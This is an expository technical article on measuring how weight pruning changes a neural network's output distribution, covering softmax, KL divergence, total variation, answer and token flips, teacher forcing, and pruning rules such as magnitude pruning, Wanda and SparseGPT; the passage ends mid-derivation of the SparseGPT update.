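# Measuring How Much Weight Pruning Changes a Neural Network's Outputs

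## Pruning, logits and what it means for outputs to be robust

Neural network pruning removes weights, the numbers adjusted during training, from a trained network by setting them to zero. An early digit reader had a few thousand weights, and a current language model has billions. Engineers prune mainly to save memory and computation, and the network often still works well afterward. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz et al., 2020) surveyed 81 papers and found that several methods shrink networks a great deal with little or no loss of accuracy.

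That tolerance is a property of the network. The basic way to measure it is to run the dense model (the trained network before any weights are removed) and the pruned model on the same inputs and compare their output distributions. If the distributions barely differ, the outputs are robust to that particular pruning. It is harder to decide how to compare the distributions and what a small or large difference implies about the network's internal computation.

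People have pruned networks for both purposes since the late 1980s. *Skeletonization*, which Mozer and Smolensky presented in 1988, trimmed units partly to improve learning and partly to understand a network as a small set of rules. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) defined a weight's saliency as the change in the training objective when that weight is deleted, and estimated it from second derivatives. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) refined the estimate and again listed rule extraction among its aims. Interest grew rapidly with deep learning in the 2010s, and recent studies prune language models with up to 72 billion weights.

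### Weights, masks and sparsity

A network is a function f(x; W) of an input x and its weights W. Blalock and colleagues write the pruned model as f(x; M ⊙ W′), where M is a binary mask with one entry per weight and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. A 1 in the mask keeps a weight, and a 0 sets it to zero. W′ can differ from W because retraining after pruning may change the remaining weights. Without retraining, W′ equals W.

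Applying the mask 1, 0, 1, 0 to the weights 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and 0.01 gives 0.8, 0, 0.3 and 0. Half of the weights are now zero, so the sparsity is 50 percent. This mask removes the two weights with the smallest absolute values, which is called magnitude pruning. Random pruning removes weights at random and serves as a baseline.

A mask can also remove weights in groups, such as a whole neuron, a whole layer, or an attention head (a component of a language model that moves information between positions in the text). This saves more computation than removing scattered weights, because the hardware can skip the missing part entirely. Removing a single head also tests whether the outputs depend on that head, whereas zeroing scattered weights tests how precise the weights need to be collectively.

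### From logits to probabilities

A classifier ends its computation with one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose an image classifier gives the logits 2, 1 and 0 to cat, fox and dog. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. After pruning, the same image produces the logits 1.2, 1.5 and 0.3. The logit shift, pruned minus dense, is −0.8, +0.5 and +0.3. The probabilities are now 0.36, 0.49 and 0.15, so the top class has changed from cat to fox. If pruning had instead added 5 to all three logits, the shift would have been much larger, but the probabilities would not have changed, because softmax depends only on differences between logits.

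Language models work the same way but with many more classes, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The last layer produces a vector called the hidden state, a matrix multiplies that vector to give one logit per token, and softmax converts the logits into the probability of each token coming next. To generate text, the model samples a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and repeats the process.

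Once the dense and pruned models pick different tokens, they continue from different texts, so any later difference reflects both the missing weights and the changed input. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, avoided this with teacher forcing, in which both models score the same fixed text and so predict each token from the same prefix. Felicio used this method to compare 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models with their dense originals. Teacher forcing doesn't measure how early errors compound when a pruned model generates its own text.

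None of this requires knowing the correct answers, but computing a loss does. The usual training objective, cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer, averaged over examples. If the animal above was a cat, pruning raised the loss on that image from 0.41 to 1.01. Training loss is the average over the examples the network learned from, and test loss is the average over examples held back from training. A network can reach a very low training loss by memorising its examples and still do badly on new data. The generalisation gap is the difference between its performance on the training data and on new data.

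Pruning can change training and test loss by very different amounts. When Le Cun and colleagues removed an entire layer from a digit-recognition network, the squared error rose tenfold on the training set but only 50% on the test set, and the network misclassified a smaller share of the test digits. Whether that network was robust to losing a layer therefore depends on which of these measures we use.

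### Fidelity and capability

A pruned model's fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the dense model's outputs, is easily confused with its capability, meaning how well it does the task. The term fidelity comes from work on distillation, in which one network (the student) is trained to imitate another (the teacher). *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) defines fidelity as the student's ability to match the teacher's predictions and distinguishes it from generalisation, the student's performance on unseen data.

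Suppose the dense model gets the first eight of ten questions right, and the pruned model gets questions 1 to 7 and question 9 right. Both models score 80 percent, but the answer to question 8 went from right to wrong and the answer to question 9 went from wrong to right, so 20 percent of the answers changed.

Something close to this happens in practice. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) counts flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right when a model is compressed. The paper mostly studies quantization, which stores weights at lower precision instead of deleting them. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about 2 percent of the original, while up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped. Only one scheme, which kept eight bits per weight, had a negligible number of flips. A smaller set of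 pruning tests showed the same pattern. The researchers pruned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with Wanda, a rule that ranks each weight by its magnitude times the size of the input it receives. As they removed more weights, accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU barely changed, but flips rose steadily. Flip counts understate how many answers changed because they omit changes from one wrong option to another.

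Dutta and colleagues conclude that compressed models need distance metrics, which compare them with the original, as well as capability metrics such as accuracy. This seems right for someone who wants a drop-in replacement, but a large distance does not necessarily mean the model is worse. Felicio pruned one copy of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model by magnitude and another by Wanda until both had the same divergence from the dense model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The two copies changed nearly the same share of token decisions, but accuracy fell 33.3 points with magnitude pruning and rose 4.8 points with Wanda.

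Research on distillation also suggests that it is unwise to infer a network's performance from its agreement with another network, or the reverse. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* describes students that generalise better than a teacher of the same architecture while failing to match it, although for large models with a real accuracy gap between student and teacher, closer imitation did improve generalisation. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance. This evidence is indirect, because distilled students are not pruned networks and the second paper measured agreement in the wording of whole responses.

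### With and without retraining

After pruning, engineers usually train the remaining weights further to recover lost accuracy. This makes sense if the goal is a small, accurate network, but it changes what the experiment tests. Pruning without retraining tests what the network can still do with the weights it already had, while pruning with retraining tests what a network with that mask can learn or relearn.

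In *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) remove weights once, after training, and make no further adjustments. They contrast this with dropout, which temporarily removes random parts of a network during training, and with "lottery ticket" research, which looks for sparse subnetworks that match the original network once retrained.

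An experiment by Wagner, Roux and colleagues in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) shows the size of the difference. They removed half the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with Wanda and measured a perplexity of 9.14 (perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better). They then kept the mask fixed and adjusted the surviving weights, one block of layers at a time, so that each block's outputs again resembled those of the dense model. Perplexity fell to 7.68. The same weights were missing in both cases, so a good part of the damage came from surviving weights that were still tuned to work with the removed ones. The boundary between pruning and repair is a little blurry in practice, because a popular method called SparseGPT updates surviving weights while it prunes. A model pruned with SparseGPT has therefore already had some repair, even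 without retraining.

Retraining a pruned network can mislead researchers about mechanism. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), experimenters pruned DistilBERT, a small language model, by removing the neurons most associated with location names. After retraining, the concept reappeared in other neurons, some of them in earlier layers. Someone who tested only the retrained model might conclude that the deleted neurons had nothing to do with place names. Retraining also changes unpruned networks. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) gave a dense vision transformer (an image classifier built like a language model) the same extra training as its pruned versions. This alone changed several measures of its neurons and internal features about as much as pruning did. Without that control, Zhang would have attributed effects of the extra training to pruning.

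### What can lie behind a robust output

Interpretability researchers try to work out which parts of a network produce a given behaviour, and how. Pruning appeals to them because it changes the network itself. If a behaviour survives the loss of most weights, the remaining network may be small enough to understand. They also measure how much pruning changes the outputs to check a proposed explanation. For example, *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) prunes a network down to a candidate circuit, a set of components meant to carry out one behaviour, and scores the circuit by how closely its output distribution matches the full model's.

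However, an output can stay the same after pruning for quite different reasons. One possible reason is that the computation is simple. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with four on-off inputs to switch on when inputs A and B were both on, and also when all four were off. One hidden unit learned the rule and another learned the exception. Removing the exception unit leaves a network that follows a single readable rule and is right in 15 of 16 cases. Kuhn and colleagues apply this interpretation to much larger image classifiers, using the fraction of weights that a network needs as a measure of its simplicity.

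Outputs may also be robust because the network holds spare copies of some components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines how the language model GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads play a large part in writing the correct name to the output. Deleting all three changes the logit margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Deleting the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual deletions. In the intact model, a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a component that does nothing, so removing one component at a time may make both the backup and the head it backs up look unimportant.

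A computation may also be spread thinly over many weights. For example, a hundred weights might each add 0.03 to a logit margin, for a total of 3. Removing any fifty leaves a margin of 1.5, so the top answer doesn't change. It survives because the margin was wide enough to lose half its support, not because the computation is simple or has a backup. The loss would appear in the output probabilities but not in a count of changed answers.

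When part of a network is removed, the rest responds, and the output reflects only the net effect. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) deleted name-retrieving heads in Pythia language models of several sizes and compared the models at the point where the lost heads had contributed 0.5 logits to the correct answer. In the 410-million-parameter model, the margin ended up slightly above its original value, while in the 12-billion-parameter model about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits stayed lost. Tolerance of damage at one model size is therefore poor evidence of tolerance at another. Much of the small model's recovery came from heads that normally push against the answer and pushed less once support for it had weakened. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) likewise argues that this opposition is already present in the intact model, so apparent repair may not come from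 a backup mechanism that activates after damage.

### Four choices in every measurement

Whether a network counts as robust to pruning can depend on which weights researchers remove, which inputs they run, which output statistic they compare and how they combine the results into a score.

He and colleagues removed layers from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Without eight of its attention layers, the model scored 62.0 on MMLU, against 62.1 before. On GSM8K, where it has to write out a solution, its score fell from 48.4 to 36.2. An experimenter who used only multiple-choice inputs would have called the model intact. The choice of weights mattered at least as much: removing eight of the other kind of layer, the MLP layers, took GSM8K to zero. (MLP layers hold more weights, so this was also a heavier cut.)

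The output statistic can be the logits, the full set of probabilities, the top token, or only whether an answer is right. In a separate experiment on a Qwen model, He and colleagues swapped in one pruned layer at a time and found that the logit vector kept nearly the same direction while the probabilities fluctuated substantially. Comparing only the direction of the logits would therefore make the outputs look more stable than comparing the probabilities would.

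A summary score then averages over inputs and often over sparsities. Kuhn and colleagues use prunability, the smallest fraction of weights they can keep without raising training loss by more than a set tolerance, which is 10 percent in their experiments. This gives one convenient number per network but discards how loss changes with pruning on either side of the threshold. Blalock and colleagues argue that papers should report a pruning method's results as a curve across different degrees of pruning, but found that most reported three points or fewer. The 81 papers they reviewed used 49 datasets and 132 network architectures, and the most common combination of dataset and architecture appeared in only 22 papers.

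## Computing the change in the output distribution from logits

Suppose a language model with a four-token vocabulary has to continue the text "The sky is". The dense model gives the logits 2.0, 1.5, 0 and −1 to *blue*, *grey*, *clear* and *dark*. The pruned model gives 1.6, 1.8, 0 and −0.9, so the logit shift Δz is −0.4, +0.3, 0 and +0.1. Softmax turns the dense logits into the distribution p = (0.558, 0.339, 0.076, 0.028) and the pruned logits into q = (0.399, 0.488, 0.081, 0.033).

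Researchers measure the gap between the two models in several ways. In the table, z and z′ are the logits of the dense and pruned models, and logarithms are natural, so KL divergence is in nats.

| Measure | Formula | Value here | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, dense to pruned | Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i) | 0.0542 | 0 to infinity |
| KL divergence, pruned to dense | Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i) | 0.0546 | 0 to infinity |
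| Total variation | ½ Σ ∣p_i − q_i∣ | 0.159 | 0 to 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = ½(p + q) | 0.0135 | 0 to 0.693 |
| Hellinger distance | √(1 − Σ √(p_i q_i)) | 0.116 | 0 to 1 |
| Token flip | 1 if the top token differs, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Cosine similarity of logits | z·z′ / (‖z‖ ‖z′‖) | 0.982 | −1 to 1 |

### Divergences between two distributions

KL divergence is easiest to understand as a change in loss. Pruning raises the loss by 0.335 nats if the next token is *blue* and lowers it by 0.365 nats if it is *grey*. Averaging the changes for all four tokens, weighted by the dense model's probabilities, gives a KL divergence of 0.054 nats. This is the expected rise in loss if the dense model's probabilities were exactly right. Those probabilities are never exactly right, so KL divergence cannot show whether pruning improved the predictions.

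The two directions nearly agree here, but they can differ a lot when one model gives a token almost no probability and the other does not. Suppose the dense model gives a token a probability of 1 percent and pruning cuts it to one in a billion. The divergence from dense to pruned is about 0.15 nats, while the divergence from pruned to dense is only about 0.01. If pruning instead raises a token from one in a billion to 1 percent, the two values swap. The dense-to-pruned direction therefore gives a larger penalty when pruning nearly eliminates a plausible token, and the reverse direction does so when pruning makes an implausible token plausible. Felicio uses the dense-to-pruned direction to measure how compression changes the dense model's own predictions, as does most work on compressed models.

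Total variation is easier to interpret. A value of 0.159 means that 15.9 percent of the probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of tokens. In the one-in-a-billion case, total variation is 0.01 in either direction, because it depends on how much probability moved and not on the ratio between old and new. This can be a weakness for some purposes, since a token that has become practically impossible counts the same as one that went from 50 to 49 percent. But Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, prefer total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence for quantized models because KL divergence has no upper limit and a few low-probability mismatches can dominate it.

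Neither total variation nor KL divergence depends on what the tokens mean. Moving probability from *blue* to *grey* increases each measure as much as moving it from *blue* to an equally likely nonsense token. If *blue* and *grey* count as the same answer, we can merge them, giving a combined probability of 0.897 before pruning and 0.887 after. Merging reduces total variation from 0.159 to 0.010 because one token's gain offsets most of the other's loss. Qamar and colleagues prove that merging tokens into answers can never increase total variation or Jensen-Shannon divergence, so the full-vocabulary value of either measure is an upper limit on its value for the merged answers.

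That guarantee doesn't extend to the usual way of scoring multiple-choice questions, which compares the options with one another and ignores every other token. Suppose options A and B hold 1.5 and 0.5 percent of the probability and pruning swaps them. Total variation is 0.01 over the whole vocabulary, but 0.5 once the two probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. This case is plausible because the option letters were mostly absent from the model's most probable tokens on the multiple-choice prompts that He and colleagues examined.

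Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. The result is always finite because the average is nonzero wherever either distribution is, and swapping the two distributions doesn't change the result. Its maximum is log 2, or 0.693 in nats. Qamar and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which makes the maximum 1 and would turn the 0.0135 in the table into 0.0195. Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities, which gives changes in rare tokens more weight than total variation does.

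For small changes, doubling the shift in every logit roughly doubles total variation and Hellinger distance but roughly quadruples KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence. A KL divergence four times as large can therefore mean that only about twice as much probability has moved.

### Two meanings of "flip"

The top token in the example changes from *blue* to *grey*. Felicio calls this a flip, and the token flip rate is the share of positions in a text where it happens. Dutta and colleagues use "flip" for an answer that changes from correct to incorrect or the reverse. If the correct continuation were *clear*, the example would be a flip in Felicio's sense but not in theirs, because both models' top tokens would be wrong.

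Dutta and colleagues don't count a change from one wrong answer to another as a flip, for two reasons. In tasks with free-form answers, two models rarely produce exactly the same wrong text, so counting every mismatch would inflate the number of flips. In multiple-choice tasks, the researchers expect users to care less about such changes. But counting these changes would raise the number of flips by 19 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, and by 43 percent on MMLU.

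*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh et al., 2026) divides answer flips into leapfrogs, where the compressed model is right and the original is wrong, and drops, where the original is right and the compressed model is wrong. The change in accuracy is the number of leapfrogs minus the number of drops, divided by the number of questions.

Neither token flips nor answer flips measure the size of a change. A top token whose probability falls from 99 to 51 percent hasn't flipped, while one whose probability falls from 50.1 to 49.9 percent may have. The two kinds of flip also apply to different units, tokens and final answers. A written solution to a mathematics problem might contain hundreds of tokens but has one final answer, so many tokens could change (from "so" to "therefore", for example) without flipping the answer, and a single changed digit could flip it.

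Readers can also mistakenly compare a flip count with a divergence computed from different outputs. Qamar and colleagues quantized the 7-billion-parameter Teuken model to four bits and tested it on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical reasoning. Accuracy went from 68.9 to 68.7 percent and 4.84 percent of answers flipped, yet total variation was 0.56. These figures are compatible because total variation here compares the models' predictions for the token right after the prompt, whereas accuracy depends on the likelihood of each complete candidate answer.

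### From the logit shift to KL divergence

Programs that generate text often divide the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the logits unchanged, a higher temperature flattens the distribution, and a lower one concentrates it on the top token. Keeping T in the equations shows how the scale of the logits affects the result. The derivation follows He and colleagues.

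Pruning changes each logit from z_i to z_i + Δz_i, which multiplies its exponential by exp(Δz_i/T). Softmax then rescales everything to sum to 1, so

q_i = p_i exp(Δz_i/T) / E_p[exp(Δz/T)]

where E_p means the average over tokens with the dense probabilities as weights. Dividing p_i by q_i and taking the logarithm gives

log(p_i / q_i) = −Δz_i/T + log E_p[exp(Δz/T)]

KL divergence is the average of the left-hand side under p. The last term is the same for every token, so averaging leaves it unchanged:

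KL(p‖q) = −E_p[Δz]/T + log E_p[exp(Δz/T)]

This is exact for a shift of any size. In the example, T is 1, the average shift is −0.1189, and the logarithm is −0.0647, which gives 0.1189 − 0.0647 = 0.0542 nats.

When the shifts are small, a second-order expansion of the logarithm gives E_p[Δz]/T plus half the variance of Δz/T. The averages cancel and leave

KL(p‖q) ≈ Var_p(Δz) / (2T²)

In the example, the average squared shift is 0.1200. Subtracting 0.0141, the square of the average shift, gives a variance of 0.1059. The approximation is half of that, 0.053, which is about 2 percent too low.

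In this formula, the change in the output distribution depends on how much the logit shifts differ from one another, mostly among tokens that had a real chance of coming next. Raising the logit of a token with a probability of one in ten thousand by a full unit adds only about 0.00005 nats.

He and colleagues tested the approximation by removing single layers from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and comparing the estimated and actual divergence at each step of generation. The estimates tracked the true values closely, including at other temperatures. But removing one layer is a fairly mild change. Felicio finds that second-order behaviour holds up to a divergence of about 0.25 nats, and realistic pruning can go well beyond that. Dutta and Aditya (2026), in *μCRASP*, removed 30 percent of the weights from vision-language models and measured average divergences of 0.92, 1.53 and 10.51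 nats per token for three pruning methods. For divergences that large, the exact formula is the safe choice, and it requires practically no extra computation once both sets of logits are available. The approximation is more useful for understanding the result, or for predicting damage from the curvature of the loss before removing any weights.

### Cosine similarity and added constants

Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two logit vectors match. In the example it is 0.982, which suggests very close agreement even though the two models give their highest logits to different tokens.

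One problem with comparing logits by cosine similarity is that adding a constant to every logit changes the similarity but not the softmax probabilities. Adding 10 to each of the pruned model's logits lowers the cosine similarity from 0.982 to 0.55, while adding 10 to both models' logits raises it from 0.982 to 0.9997. The KL divergence is 0.054 with or without these shifts. Subtracting the mean from each logit vector before comparing the vectors removes the effect of the constant and gives a cosine similarity of 0.978.

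Cosine similarity also has the opposite problem: it can stay the same when the probabilities change, and centring doesn't fix this. If pruning had also doubled the logits, to 3.2, 3.6, 0 and −1.8, the cosine similarity would still be 0.982 because the direction would be the same, but the KL divergence from the dense model would be 0.19.

A large vocabulary makes cosine similarity even less informative. He and colleagues show that, for small shifts, it falls below 1 by roughly ‖Δz⊥‖² / (2‖z‖²), where Δz⊥ is the part of the shift perpendicular to the original logits. Every token counts equally in this expression, however improbable it is. Suppose the example had 100,000 extra junk tokens, each with a logit of −15 that pruning doesn't change. Together they would hold about 0.2 percent of the probability, so the KL divergence would hardly change and pruning would still flip the top token. But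 they would account for nearly all of the logit vector's length, so the cosine similarity would differ from 1 by less than one part in a hundred million. It is therefore unsurprising that He and colleagues found stable logit directions alongside unstable probabilities.

### Logit scale and confidence

KL divergence is fairly simple to compare between two pruned copies of one dense model because both are measured against that model. Comparing the robustness of two different networks is harder because KL divergence also depends on how confident each network was before pruning.

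Suppose a second network is identical to the first except that every weight in its final layer is twice as large. All its logits are doubled, so it always picks the same answer as the first network. Pruning the same weights from both networks changes the second network's logits from 4, 3, 0 and −2 to 3.2, 3.6, 0 and −1.8. Its KL divergence is 0.220 nats, compared with 0.054 for the first network, and its total variation is 0.326, compared with 0.159. By these measures the second network looks much less robust, although pruning changes exactly the same answers in both. KL divergence roughly quadruples because doubling the logits has the same effect as halving the temperature, which appears as T² in the variance formula.

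Higher confidence can also reduce the divergence. If the dense logit for *blue* were 8 instead of 2, its probability would be 99.8 percent. The original shift of −0.4, +0.3, 0 and +0.1 would then produce a divergence of only about 0.0005 nats, roughly a hundredth of the value in the example, because the variance in the formula is small when nearly all the probability is on one token. A network could therefore appear robust because pruning barely changes its logits, or because training left it so confident that even sizeable logit changes have little effect on its output distribution.

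Comparisons between networks therefore need to control for confidence. One option is to choose a temperature for each dense network so that their predictions are equally spread out on the test inputs, then apply that temperature to the network's pruned copies. The temperature should be fitted only on the dense network, since refitting it after pruning could hide over- or underconfidence that pruning caused. Another option is to report token flips alongside the divergence, because dividing both models' logits by the same temperature doesn't change which token ranks first. Felicio notes that total variation becomes the flip indicator as the temperature approaches zero. Flips still depend on how close the leading tokens were in the dense model, so that gap is worth reporting too.

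### Measuring a language model token by token

With a real language model, the same calculation takes place at every position in a text:

1. Choose a text, either existing prose or responses that the dense model wrote earlier, and split it into tokens.
2. Run the dense model over the text and save its logits at each position.
3. Run the pruned model over exactly the same tokens.
4. At each position, turn both sets of logits into probabilities at the same temperature, compute the divergences, and check whether the top token changed.
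5. Average over positions.

This procedure uses teacher forcing. The documentation page *Perplexity* describes the same two passes for a measuring tool in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. The tool reports the average and percentiles of the KL divergence, along with "same top p", which is 100 percent minus the token flip rate.

The choice of text affects what the measurements show. Felicio first had some models continue raw encyclopaedia text by always picking the most probable token, and many got stuck in loops. At least 99 percent of the sequences from the Gemma models repeated more than half of their four-token phrases. Measurements on such text mainly show how well a pruned model continues a repetition, so Felicio discarded the text.

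When the text consists of prompts and responses, the experimenter must also choose which positions to count. Nikolić and colleagues keep the prompt as context but score only the predictions of response tokens, because the model never has to generate the prompt. They average over all response tokens, so long responses have more influence than short ones. Dutta and colleagues average within each answer option, then over options and questions. Suppose a 10-token response has a divergence of 0.1 nats per token and a 90-token response has 0.01. Pooling the tokens gives 0.019 nats, while averaging the two responses gives 0.055 nats, so researchers should report which average they used.

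If the dense model samples the responses from its own distribution, the expected sum of the per-token KL divergences equals the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. *ReCal* (2026), a paper on restoring pruned models, applies this standard identity, known as the chain rule. The pruned model doesn't need to generate any text. The identity doesn't hold for encyclopaedia text, or for responses made by always taking the top token, because neither is a sample from the dense model.

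*ReCal* combines the identity with another standard result, that total variation is at most √(KL/2). In the four-token example, this limit is 0.165, close to the actual value of 0.159. Over whole responses, the limit soon becomes useless. At 0.054 nats per token, the sum passes 2 nats after 37 tokens, and the limit then exceeds 1, the maximum possible total variation. Distributions over long answers can therefore differ considerably even when the average divergence per token is small.

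### Keeping only the top tokens

Saving the dense model's full output takes a lot of space. A version of Qwen that Nikolić and colleagues study has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, and its probabilities take about 485 kilobytes per position, or roughly 500 gigabytes for a million positions. Keeping only the 60 most probable tokens at each position reduces the total to less than half a gigabyte, but the measured change then depends on how the calculation treats the rest of the vocabulary.

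Felicio keeps the dense model's top 64 tokens and merges the rest into a single "other" category. Merging can lower the divergence but not raise it. In a check against the full vocabulary, the KL divergence was typically 0.3 percent larger and the total variation 0.1 percent larger, although for one configuration in twenty the gaps were at least 11 and 7 percent. *ShortOPD* (2026), which retrains pruned language models to imitate the originals, does much the same with the top 100 tokens.

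Nikolić and colleagues take the top tokens of each model separately and rescale each set to sum to 1. If one of the dense model's top tokens is missing from the compressed model's set, they give it a log-probability of −10 to keep the result finite. They argue that tokens outside the top few hardly matter, since generation almost never samples them. But the rescaled figure is no longer a lower limit on the full divergence. Keeping two tokens in the four-token example gives 0.060 nats with rescaling and 0.0541 with an "other" category, against a true value of 0.0542. Keeping only one would give 10 nats with rescaling, because each model's top token is missing from the other's list. The researchers keep at least 20 tokens, which makes such an extreme result much less likely, but figures from the two methods are still not interchangeable.

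Reconstructing the missing tail is riskier. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) reports a test on four models that kept the top logits exactly and fitted a smooth curve to the rest. The reconstructed distribution differed from the true one by an average of 0.019 to 0.030 nats with 500 exact logits, and 0.060 to 0.085 with 100. Many compressed models differ from their originals by less than that.

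When a change is large, the top tokens seem to account for most of it. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's predictions under two different prompts. In the high-divergence cases the researchers inspected, 20 tokens accounted for over 90 percent of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Those cases involved a changed prompt instead of missing weights, and the researchers chose them for their high divergence, so they are weaker evidence about small changes spread across the vocabulary.

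### Ties and rounding errors

Many language models run in bf16, a 16-bit number format with only eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.125 apart, so two tokens with slightly different logits can round to the same number. Felicio found exact ties for first place at between 0.15 and 6.21 percent of positions, depending on the model and text, with a median of 1.16 percent. Almost any disturbance can change which of the tied tokens the software picks. For the mildest compression, most flips in the top token came from such ties. To address this, Felicio computed the final layer in 32-bit precision.

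The llama.cpp tool introduces error by rounding the reference logits to 16-bit integers to save space. This rounding alone produces an average KL divergence of 0.00055 nats when the tool compares the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with itself. The tool's documentation reports 0.00136 nats for an 8-bit version of the model, so the rounding error is 40 percent as large as the measured change. In a comparison of Llama 3 in two 16-bit formats, the top token differed at 0.26 percent of positions. Some positions also had slightly negative KL values, which must come from rounding because KL divergence cannot be negative.

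Anyone measuring the effect of light pruning should first compare two runs of the dense model, using the same software and storage format. Differences no larger than those between the two dense runs cannot be attributed to pruning.

### When a few tokens dominate the average

Most tokens in a text are easy to predict, and pruning often leaves those predictions almost unchanged. In llama.cpp's measurements of a 4-bit version of Llama 3, the median change in the correct token's probability was −0.02 percentage points, but at one position in a thousand the probability fell by more than 56 points. A few large changes can therefore account for most of an average over positions.

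KL divergence is especially prone to this because it grows with the square of small shifts. For example, pruning might slightly disturb every prediction in a 100-token text, giving each token a divergence of 0.01 nats. In another text of the same length, it might badly damage one prediction, with a divergence of 1 nat, and leave the other 99 unchanged. Both texts have an average divergence of 0.01 nats per token.

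Felicio measures this concentration by taking the square root of the divergence at each token, averaging the roots, and dividing by the square root of the average divergence. The result is 1 for the first text and 0.1 for the second. In real measurements, it was typically 0.75 on natural text and 0.38 on GSM8K, where the model is nearly certain at most steps of a solution and uncertain at only a few. This greater concentration is the main reason the same average KL divergence corresponds to fewer changed tokens on GSM8K. Total variation and Hellinger distance grow in proportion to small shifts, so averaging them over tokens distorts comparisons between texts much less than averaging KL divergence does.

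Percentiles are also useful, and Nikolić and colleagues compute the median and the 90th and 99th percentiles of KL divergence as well as the average. When the damage is severe, the full distribution is even more informative. Dutta and Aditya found that the divergences formed two separate peaks for the pruning method with an average of 10.51 nats per token, so the average alone would poorly describe the divergence at a typical token.

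## Choosing which weights to remove and turning the results into a score

A divergence compares the dense model with one pruned copy, but even a network with only 100 weights has about 10²⁹ possible copies with half of the weights removed. A removal rule picks one of these copies, or a random sample of them, and the choice of rule can completely change the result. Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, pruned small image classifiers in three ways without retraining. When they removed the smallest weights first, accuracy often dropped only slightly, even with 80 percent of the weights gone. When they removed weights at random, accuracy fell gradually and reached its minimum at around 80 percent removal. When they removed the largest weights first, accuracy collapsed after only a few percent of the weights were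 gone.

### Rules for removing individual weights

Random pruning uses no information about the weights, so it measures how much the outputs depend on a typical set of weights of a given size.

Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest |W_ij|, so the resulting change in outputs measures how much the small weights matter collectively. The weights can be ranked within each layer or across the whole network. Suppose a network's first layer has the weights 0.1 and 0.2 and its second has 1 and 2. At 50 percent sparsity, per-layer pruning removes 0.1 and 1, while global pruning removes 0.1 and 0.2, leaving no weights to carry the input to the second layer.

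A small weight can still matter if it receives a large input. If a neuron computes 0.1·x₁ + 1·x₂, and x₁ is typically 100 while x₂ is typically 1, the smaller weight contributes ten times as much. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, designed Wanda for this situation, because large language models have a few hidden features about 100 times larger than the rest. The score for the weight from input j to output i is

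S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

where ‖X_j‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared values of input j over all tokens of a sample text, known as the calibration text. For each layer in turn, Wanda works as follows:

1. Run the calibration text through the layers already pruned and record the norm of each input to the current layer.
2. Multiply each weight's absolute value by the norm of its input.
3. For each output neuron, set the lowest-scoring share of its incoming weights to zero.

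The result shows how much the outputs depend on connections that carry little signal on ordinary text.

The results also depend on the group within which weights are compared, so "magnitude pruning at 50 percent" does not fully describe an experiment. Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which has a perplexity of 5.68 before pruning. Magnitude pruning gave a perplexity of 17.29 when weights were compared within a layer, 13.41 within each output neuron, and 8.86 among weights that multiply the same input. Wanda gave 7.95 within a layer and 7.26 within each output neuron.

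SparseGPT, which Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, introduced, works through the model one layer at a time. For each layer, it looks for a mask M and adjusted weights Ŵ that keep the layer's outputs close to the originals, by approximately minimising

‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

Let H = XXᵀ, a matrix that records how strongly the inputs vary together. Removing weight m from a row, and then adjusting the rest of that row as well as possible, leaves a squared error of

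ε_m = w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm

and the best adjustment to the row is

δ = −(w_m / [H⁻¹]_mm) · H⁻¹_{:,m}

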